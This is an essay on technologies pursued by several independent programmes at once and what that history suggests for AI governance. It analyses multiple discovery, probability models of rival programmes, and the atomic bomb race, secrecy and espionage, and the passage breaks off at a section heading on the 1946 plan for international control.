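# Technologies developed by several independent programmes at once, and what their history suggests for AI governance

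## What changes when any one of several programmes can succeed

Disjunctive development is the development of a technology by several programmes or routes, any one of which is enough to produce it. A programme is an organised effort by a state, company or research group to reach a technical capability. Several states sought an atomic bomb in the 1940s, dozens of companies and institutes sought a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, and a number of American and Chinese companies now train similar AI models. In each case the technology could arrive even if the leading organisation failed or gave up. Writers on AI governance study the older cases to learn whether anyone can slow, steer or limit a technology that several parties pursue at once.

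In logic, a disjunction ("A or B or C") is true if any of its parts is true, while a conjunction ("A and B and C") is true only if all of them are. Most single engineering projects are conjunctive. A crewed Moon landing, for example, needs the rocket, the lander and the re-entry capsule all to work. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Now suppose that five independent programmes each have a 70% chance of *failing*. The chance that all of them fail is the same 17%, so the technology arrives in the other 83% of cases. An opponent can stop the single project by blocking one step, but has to block every programme to be sure of stopping the technology.

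Real efforts mix the two. Each programme is conjunctive internally, though a rich one may hedge among several routes, as the American bomb project did with its methods of making fissile material. If every programme needs the same scarce input, whoever controls that input can hold them all up. Supply-side control, which tries to stop a technology spreading by restricting the materials, equipment or knowledge it requires, depends on finding such a bottleneck. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a long list of bans and finds one in nuclear weapons. Governments could not keep the general secrets, but the engineering was hard enough that they could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. On Sandberg's reading, bans can work where the infrastructure is large, costly and visible, where few people want the technology, or where there is a single point of decision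 and enforcement. They tend to fail where small hidden workshops suffice, where the incentives are strong, or where many developers or regulators have a say. Disjunctive development removes the single point of decision but may leave the visible infrastructure in place.

### Multiple discovery

A century ago, social scientists were arguing about a similar pattern in science called multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups make the same discovery or invention without copying. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the usual examples: calculus (Newton and Leibniz), evolution (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at nearly the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are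 Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton supplied the explanation that later writers took up. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem, either because society needs the answer or because the science has led there. Many people can then make the same discovery at about the same time, even if they have never met. Talent still matters in Merton's account, because a scientist of genius does the work of many lesser ones, who would between them have made the same discoveries.

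Merton also made a bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, says one of the more plausible arguments for it is that scientists worry about priority as if rivals were close behind. Hardly any evidence could count against the claim, because even a discovery made only once can be explained as a race that ended early. Merton himself called it "the apparently incorrigible hypothesis", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

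Critics have also questioned whether the discoveries on such lists were really the same. The answer depends largely on how broadly the compiler describes them. "The light bulb" has at least three claimants (Edison, Swan and Lodygin), but a lamp with one particular filament would have fewer. The economist Don Patinkin applied a strict standard to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. He judged each supposed forerunner by the "central message" of their work, and rejected both Michał Kalecki and the Stockholm School as anticipators. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that this standard neglects the established sociology of knowledge. A single dispute in economics doesn't show how many of the 148 cases would pass such a test. The critics' objection is weaker anyway for technologies that matter to governments, because capability matters more there than mechanism. Two bombs that work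 differently can each destroy a city, even though they are different inventions.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton raised a harder problem, which is that chance alone produces multiples, even when the times are not especially ripe. If many scientists try for many possible discoveries, and each attempt is independent and unlikely to succeed, the number of successes per discovery follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. With an average of one success per discovery, 37% of the discoveries are made by nobody, 37% by one person, 18% by two people and 8% by three or more. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that a distribution of this kind predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. This fit is also evidence against inevitability, since it implies that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never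 made. A later test on 579 multiples gave the most support to chance and the next most to the spirit of the age.

### Five programmes, with and without a common hurdle

For anyone who hopes to prevent a technology, it matters a great deal whether programmes succeed independently or because of a shared cause. Suppose five programmes each have a 30% chance of success, and the outcome of one neither affects nor helps predict the outcome of another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Closing one programme, a fifth of the field, lowers that chance to 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, a drop of seven percentage points. Closing a second lowers it by ten more, a third by fifteen, a fourth by twenty-one, and the last by thirty. The earliest closures therefore reduce the chance least, which is one reason why partial agreements look so unattractive to those who would have to go first.

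The chance that at least one programme succeeds falls if all five depend on the same uncertain science. In this example, the science permits success with probability 0.4. If it does, each programme succeeds with probability 0.75, and if it does not, they all fail. Each programme still has a 30% chance (0.4 × 0.75), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 40%, because at least one of the five is almost certain to succeed if the science permits it and none can if it does not.

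| | Independent | Common hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| A given programme succeeds | 30% | 30% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 83% | 40% |
| At least one succeeds after one closes | 76% | 40% |
| At least one succeeds after three close | 51% | 38% |
| At least two of five succeed, if any does | 57% | 99% |
| Programme B succeeds, given that A has | 30% | 75% |
| Programme B succeeds, given that A has failed | 30% | 11% |

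In this example, closing one programme barely changes the chance that at least one succeeds, which falls from 39.96% to 39.84%. Closing three lowers it only to 37.5%. Someone who treats the programmes' chances as independent will therefore be far too confident that the technology is coming, and too hopeful that only one party will end up with it. When programmes share a common hurdle, a lone success is very rare, and a rival that hears of a success raises its estimate of its own chances from 30% to 75%.

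A common hurdle should produce more discoveries with many separate authors than the Poisson formula predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for this excess in four collections: Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later list of 1,434, a set of 880 from the Protein Data Bank (an archive of molecular structures) and 624 breakthroughs that they identified from citations. All four had a long tail that the Poisson formula does not fit. This need not contradict Simonton's result. Most multiples have only two or three authors, so a Poisson curve can probably account for most of the variation and still fit the cases with many authors poorly.

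The citation data are the weakest part of this evidence. Li and colleagues identified multiples with the disruption index, which scores a paper by how far later work cites it without also citing its sources. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the index as a valid instrument, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that it can hide simultaneous discoveries completely when one co-discoverer cites the other. The other three collections do not use the index, so they still give some support to the finding that multiples depend on one another. Li and colleagues also say that their results support Merton on inevitability, but this is a weaker inference, because a pattern among the discoveries people made cannot show how many they missed. They also treat the double helix as an independent discovery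 by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling alongside Watson and Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

### How long the leader stays alone

The lead is the time between the first programme's success and the next programme's. Its length can be estimated with a simple model in which each of n programmes has the same constant chance of success per year and would take T years on average by itself. Together they succeed at n times the rate of one, so the first success comes after T/n years on average. Because the chance of success is constant, each of the remaining n − 1 programmes would still take T more years on average by itself. The next success therefore comes T/(n − 1) years after the first, on average.

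With T at ten years and five programmes, the first success arrives after 2 years on average, and its lead over the second averages 2.5 years. If one programme closes at the outset, the average wait for the first success rises by six months, to 2.5 years. Adding programmes brings the first success forward and shortens the lead. With ten programmes, the first success takes 1 year on average and the lead averages 1.1 years. Individual leads vary widely. When the mean is 2.5 years, about one lead in three lasts less than a year, and about one in seven lasts more than five.

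Programmes are seldom equal, and a point like Merton's about genius applies to them. If one of the five works three times as fast as each of the others, the first success comes after 1.4 years on average. If the fast programme wins, its average lead is still 2.5 years, because the lead depends only on how fast the other four work.

Real gaps tend to be shorter than the model implies, for two reasons. One is shared prerequisites. Suppose all five programmes are waiting for the same missing piece, such as a new instrument, and each needs an average of two more years once it exists, instead of ten. The first success then comes about five months after the instrument, and the second six months later. The gap is short because the programmes did most of their waiting together. The other reason is leakage, which occurs when knowledge passes from one programme to another through publication, spying,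 staff moves, or just the news that the technology works. If the first success halves the time that each of the other four still needs, the average lead drops from 2.5 years to 1.25.

News of a success can also make rivals stop. Clancy notes that in academic science and patenting, people who could have made a discovery themselves usually turn to something else when they hear of it, because whoever comes second gets little credit and no patent. A government that learns of a rival's new weapon instead has an incentive to develop its own.

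This matters for interpreting the measured rates of multiple discovery, which are low. Clancy collects several. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists reported that someone had anticipated their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results before publishing, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Millions of applications succeeded in that period, so at most about 0.02% faced a simultaneous invention. Clancy then calculates, much as above, that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so in the next twenty years.

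Most ideas, then, have no one else ready to discover them if the first discoverer fails. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest, and a technology that several states or companies are already paying for is plainly in the first group. But rivals who cannot read one another's work may not keep working on the same subjects. When the First World War divided the scientific world, the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the subjects the two sides worked on grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Some of what looks like independent discovery in peacetime probably happens because everyone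 has read the same journals.

### The technologies that never arrived

The main weakness of reasoning from historical cases is that they mostly cover technologies that somebody built, such as the atomic bomb. Technologies that several programmes sought and none achieved seldom get a history, and those that nobody sought because of some early act of restraint get one even less often. Merton saw the same difficulty in science, where we ordinarily know who made a discovery but usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. He therefore warned that if funders cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery that looked inevitable may fail to happen, at least for a time.

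The size of the distortion depends on how much the programmes had in common. When the five programmes with a common hurdle produced the technology, three or four of them typically succeeded. A historian who studies only technologies that arrived would therefore put each programme's chance of success at 75%, when it was 30% beforehand. If the programmes were independent, the same mistake would give an estimate of 36%. So the distortion is worst when a shared scientific unknown decides the outcome, as it often does for the unproven technologies that forecasters assess.

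Looking only at successes also makes technologies seem harder to stop than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, is that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology could give them. But "eventually" could mean a very long time. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the machining of Babbage's own day was probably precise enough. A delay that long would be enough for almost anyone who wanted more time to prepare for a dangerous technology.

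Adding the absent technologies to the sample is of limited help, because it is often unclear why a technology is absent. Sandberg counts the restrictions on human reproductive cloning, weather modification as a weapon and blinding lasers among the more successful. But there was very little demand for cloning, and weather modification was unreliable when states agreed in 1977 not to use it in war. The protocol against blinding lasers is a better example of restraint, since governments agreed to it in 1995, when production seemed imminent and before anyone had used such a weapon on a battlefield. A partial remedy is to take the technologies that were developed and study the programmes that failed, that their sponsors cancelled, or that a capable state or company never started.

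### Four questions for every case

Cases as unlike as a bomb and a vaccine need common terms before anyone can compare them. Four questions supply these.

1. How independent were the programmes? They may have relied on the same published science, the same suppliers or the same few experts, and one may have copied another outright. The answer decides which column of the table above a case resembles.
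2. How long did the leader's lead last, and what did it buy? A lead of several years is worth little if the leader cannot turn it into something lasting, such as a treaty, a market or a safer design.
3. What did the rivals know of one another? Programmes respond to the race they believe they are in. A government may hurry because of a competitor that has already given up, or relax while one is close behind.
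4. Which attempts at restraint or control worked, and by what means? An attempt may aim at delay, at fewer holders of the technology or at outright prevention, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at the others. Where it took the form of an agreement, much turned on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its word.

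## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949: many programmes and one early success

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks, and in January 1939 physicists everywhere read about the process, called fission. Splitting a nucleus releases energy, and if it also releases enough neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and Lev Landau in the Soviet Union had the same idea in 1934, but neither knew of a material that would sustain one. Once fission was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of one another, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic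 Bomb* (2022). Such close timing is what one would expect if they had all lacked the same piece of information.

Several of the government programmes that followed grew from the same published paper. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces the British and German programmes to this report. George Thomson, a physicist in London, warned the British government, while two groups of German scientists wrote separately to their own ministries. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. The United States set up a small committee in October 1939, after Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. By 1941 Japan had a programme that soon employed about 100 researchers.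 The physicists in all five programmes had read the same journals, so the programmes became independent only when war and censorship cut them off from one another.

### Several routes, and money for nearly all of them

Ord sets out what a bomb required in a diagram of nested boxes. Boxes stacked vertically are all necessary and boxes side by side are alternatives, so any unbroken column from top to bottom is a complete route to a bomb. At the top level, a programme needed the basic concepts, a major political commitment and the development of the bomb itself. The bomb could use either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from the common form. To get uranium-235, a programme had to separate it from natural uranium by centrifuge, electromagnets or diffusion. To get plutonium, it had to build a reactor containing a moderator (a substance that slows neutrons),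 which could be graphite or heavy water.

The colour of each box shows its difficulty, from steps that almost any major power could manage within a year to those that required the largest industrial project ever undertaken. Ord judged difficulty partly by how many programmes failed at a step. This is reasonable, but a step that two programmes got wrong through bad luck will look harder than it was. The diagram also leaves out the order of the steps and the looser connections between them, such as how reactor experiments helped physicists designing a uranium bomb.

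The Americans knew about every branch and funded nearly all of them in parallel because they could not tell in advance which would work. They wanted a bomb before Germany had one and before the war ended, and time was scarcer than money. This approach was expensive. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the budget, most of it for the separation plants, while the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 20% and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, only 4%. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But plutonium was scientifically riskier. It turned out to need a much more difficult type of bomb than the physicists had planned, and Ord suspects that they might have abandoned it if they had foreseen the problem.

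American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord finds it remarkable that two such different routes finished within three days of each other after three years of serious work. He attributes this partly to coincidence and partly to good scheduling, since managers could move money and people to whichever route was falling behind. Three days understates the gap a little, because it measures the time between the attacks, and the Americans had already exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July. Even a gap of a few weeks is small, though, and it shows how closely a shared budget and deadline can align the progress of two routes. Late in the war, engineers realised that the methods of separating uranium each worked best at a different stage of enrichment, so they ran them one after another instead of treating them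 as alternatives. The exception was the centrifuge, which the Americans abandoned during the war and small teams made work afterwards.

By the end of August 1945 the American programme had spent $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The government spent $15 million on the programme in the three years up to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of GDP, and in June of that year the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. A country at war could afford the programme, since its total cost equalled about nine days of American war spending.

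Early forecasts of the cost were far too low. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a plant to make uranium-235 for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, expected to spend $400 million and to have bombs around the beginning of 1945. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian, notes that Bush was wrong about the cost by a factor of five but about the date by only some six months. He considers the accuracy of the date something of a coincidence, because the work did not go as Bush had planned.

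### Where the other programmes stalled

The American programme differed from the rest more in political commitment than in physics, and it owed much of that commitment to the British. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need pounds of uranium-235, not tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD. As refugees, the two could not sit on it, but Thomson, its chairman, arranged for them to act as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied,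 and persuaded several influential Americans to act.

Wellerstein calls this the real turning point and doubts that the more famous letter from Einstein and Szilard had much effect on when the bomb arrived. Grace's study reached a similar conclusion. According to *New report* (2015), a summary of the study by its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the letter did alert Roosevelt, but the committee it led to does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. The acceleration began when Bush took control of the research. In September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project.

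The German government made a moderate commitment in 1939, well before the Americans did. But German physicists mismeasured how well graphite works as a moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure, and abandoned it. That left heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British physicists made the same mistake about graphite until the Americans told them of it. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published their result, but they considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator were evenly mixed. They calculated that these would need enriched uranium, so reactors seemed out of reach. When spies reported in 1943 that the Western programmes were working on reactors with natural uranium, the Soviet physicists looked at other arrangements and found a good one almost immediately. The Americans spent two years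 assuming a uranium bomb design that would have fizzled, before learning of the mistake from the British.

All five programmes faced the same physics but mostly made different mistakes, and nearly every correction came from an ally or a spy. The Germans had neither and never found their error about graphite. Ord advises teams to recheck their early assumptions, since none of the steps the programmes got wrong was very hard, and each setback lasted because nobody rechecked the work. Because of the corrections between allies, counting Britain and the United States as two separate successes or failures is also misleading. British scientists joined the American project in 1943, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without them. Groves said both that British help was not vital and that there would probably have been no bomb without it.

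Bad measurements only partly explain why Germany failed. In April 1942 a German team showed that an experimental reactor could multiply neutrons, three months before the Americans did, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. But Germany was short of scientists, after 14 physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes had left soon after Hitler took power, and its leading physicists did not press for a large programme. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources a bomb would need, and that Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the problem, hid the answer,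 or never tried very hard to find it.

Holloway reports an estimate of about 1,000 people for the whole German project, and puts the Soviet project at a similar size or smaller in early 1945. In May 1945 the Soviet project's leaders asked for only 400 more staff. Japan was short of uranium, and Britain could not spare the industrial capacity. Five states had sought a bomb, but in the last years of the war only the United States was building the factories to make one. If the Americans had stopped in 1943, probably no other state would have had a bomb in 1945 or for some years after.

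### Szilard's attempt to keep the physics secret

Szilard had worried about a chain reaction long before anyone could produce one. He patented the idea in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Wellerstein thinks the patent was meant mainly to interest the British authorities, which it failed to do. Grace's study found that it made no difference to secrecy either.

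Fission made the danger much easier to believe in. Szilard, now in New York, approached Fermi at Columbia University about secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In March 1939, when both men had evidence that fission released neutrons, they met the physicist Edward Teller to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to publish but was outvoted two to one, and he accepted the result. Prominent British physicists agreed to join the scheme, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along.

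The French did not agree to secrecy, and in early April they cabled that they would publish. Weart reconstructs their reasons from letters and interviews, and finds that they mostly distrusted the arrangement. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February to say that a cable might follow, but for weeks none came. Fermi had also written, but had not mentioned secrecy. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the key result. The French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted by a few refugees, and if others published first, the French might lose the credit and funding for their work on nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away.

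Keeping the secret required every laboratory's cooperation, because any one of them could give it away. Ord connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences. A vote, like the one Fermi accepted in New York, remedies this only among people who agree to be bound by it.

Weart says the campaign "failed disastrously", because the French paper set off the rival programmes. But withholding the paper would probably only have delayed them, since several physicists had already seen that a chain reaction was possible and Soviet scientists were studying the conditions for one. It might also have delayed the Allied bomb, because the British programme that the paper helped to start later spurred the Americans to act.

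A second effort to keep fission research secret, in 1940, went better. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make what is now called plutonium. Fermi lost his temper but agreed to withhold his measurement of graphite. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery closely related to Turner's prediction because they had not noticed its connection with fission. This caused an uproar, and within weeks the physicist Gregory Breit had arranged for journals to send him all papers on fission before publication. American physicists set up this censorship of their whole field without help from the government.

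Weart thinks Fermi's graphite result might have changed the course of the war if German scientists had read it. Ord is less sure, because the Soviet measurement appeared in a prominent American journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed it. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein thinks the campaign's most important result was that the physicists' system of review turned step by step into military secrecy and lasted beyond the war it was designed for.

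### What the Soviet Union learned, and what it was worth

Secrecy was also a clue for Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

Much more came from spies. John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, sent a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, when American scientists had barely seen it. The German physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the British programme and then at Los Alamos, supplied the most valuable material, including a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. After the war one Soviet source put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. For a long time Soviet leaders made little use of this material. The German army was approaching Moscow when the MAUD summary arrived, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret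 police, suspected a trick. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, did not see the report until about a year later. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, describes how Kurchatov then used what he learned to suggest promising lines of research to colleagues, without telling them where the ideas came from.

The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure for Fuchs alone, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said it was one or two years at most, because everything still had to be worked out and built, according to an interviewer quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months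 to two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that spying saved about two or three years. These are all estimates, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists published the secret record to show how much they had done themselves.

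In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Groves had tried to cause this shortage, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's supply of high-grade ore. This early attempt at supply-side control hampered the Soviet programme for a while. But Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first reactor, and prospectors then found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Uranium is common in poorer ores, so control of the rich ones could only delay a rival programme. The captured stockpile alone may have saved the Soviet Union about as much time as all its spying did, on the low estimates.

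The most valuable information about the bomb was that it worked, and nobody could hide that after Hiroshima. Ord compares the earlier position of governments to an auction in which every bidder pays but only some win anything. A state might spend a fortune and get nothing, and before 1945 no one knew how much a bomb would cost. Hiroshima removed much of that uncertainty, and Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity, in a country devastated by war. Proof of feasibility was probably not the only reason for the change. Soviet leaders also saw from Hiroshima how much the bomb could do for American power, which they had not grasped from years of accurate intelligence reports. Both effects came at once, so the case does not show how much difference the technical proof alone would have made.

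Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the project, known as the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it because the scientists were about to disperse and would talk, and he wanted to make clear what they could say and what would put them in prison. It covered reactors and the separation of uranium but left out key details of the plutonium bomb and, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* notes, said hardly anything about plutonium chemistry. A group of physicists in Pennsylvania used it as a starting point and worked out much more themselves. The Soviet Union already knew most of what was in it and used it mainly to check its spies' reports. But the censors removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line learned that the problem was important.

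Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years. The lead brought less bargaining power than one might expect. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and Soviet leaders knew from Fuchs how few there were. According to Carnegie Quarterly, American officials never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions, and Stalin, who expected threats, took a harder line in negotiations to show that he was not afraid. A plan to place atomic energy under international control also failed during these years.

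### A race against a rival that had stopped

Many scientists joined the Allied programmes because they feared a German bomb. That fear peaked in the middle of 1942, as Wellerstein shows in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German effort and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues. His assumption had some basis, since the two programmes had been at a similar stage until then, but he was also using the memo to argue for more resources for his own project. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort, and they wrongly believed that the Americans were very unlikely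 to succeed either.

The Allies corrected their mistake slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making little progress. It had an informant in German scientific publishing, could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and saw no sign of large factories. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb seemed unlikely, but that he could not accept this as final while the contrary remained possible. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was talking about the race in the past tense. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of an Allied mission that followed the troops into Europe, concluded from interviews and from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The mission confirmed this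 in the spring of 1945, when it seized the remaining equipment and scientists.

The project carried on at full speed. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, a member of the British team, left Los Alamos in December 1944 because his reason for being there had gone, and Wellerstein says he was the only one who did. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a private conversation, but it fits the wider pattern that the project had acquired other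 purposes by the time the original rival dropped out.

Better information about rival programmes would not necessarily have slowed work on the bomb. Ord points out that some American scientists might have stopped if they had known in 1942 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but that the Germans would very likely have expanded their own work if they had known what the Americans were doing. The main aim of Manhattan Project secrecy was to keep them from finding out. It is uncertain how well this worked. Wellerstein notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because German leaders might have had reports and not believed them, as Beria did.

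### Ord's warning about leaks

Ord concludes from this history that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Some people have suggested that developers should instead turn to safety and control shortly before AI reaches general intelligence, but this only works if the leader is far enough ahead to stop and do the safety work. Ord argues that even a developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. Those rivals would then be just behind it, leaving almost no time for safety work.

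Ord does not show how he arrived at the range, but dates given elsewhere in his report allow a rough check.

| | Worked out on paper | Confirmed by experiment | Reached the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb is feasible during the war | July 1941 | July 1945 | September 1941 |
| Plutonium can be used in a bomb | May 1940 | Early 1941 | March 1943 |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | July 1939 | Late 1942 | March 1943 |

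Measured from the first theoretical work, the delays run from two months to nearly four years, so Ord's upper figure is too low. Measured from the experiment, the delay was about two years for plutonium and a few months for the reactor. The news that a bomb was feasible leaked nearly four years before anyone tested one. Ord's range is about right if a "breakthrough" means a result that has been shown to work.

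The next step in the argument, that rivals who have the ideas must be close behind, is weaker. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but still needed almost four years to test one, because it had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. By Ord's own figures, science made up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. How much time a leak would save an AI developer's rivals depends on what leaks, and on how much of the work is ideas and how much is industrial construction like that at Oak Ridge. A spy who copied a finished AI model would have the product itself, not just a description of it.

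Ord also raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied with such success. It had built up large networks before the war, and many of its agents were communists who wanted no payment. It was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it industrial information and even a little uranium. German and Japanese spies appear to have achieved very little. Ord still guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could move people to leak as communism once did. He may be right, but the evidence for the range of two months to two years comes from one very successful spy service working against two countries.

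Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds that they disagree about secrecy. Some of these works go further than Ord and argue that secrecy does harm by damaging deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs.

The same history contains a better argument for Ord's conclusion, one that does not depend on spies. A developer that plans to do its safety work at the end has to know how far ahead it is, and in 1942 the Americans thought they were behind a German programme that was about to be cut back. They also worked on their own gravest safety question early. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might, in theory, set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. The physicists did the calculations immediately, three years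 before the first test, and satisfied themselves that it could not happen. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project could check their calculations.

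## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries would join it in handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. No other country had a bomb yet, although the Soviet Union was ten months into its crash programme. The offer was the only serious attempt to replace rival atomic programmes with a shared one. It had failed by the end of the year, and people who want a single international project for AI still argue about why.

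### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

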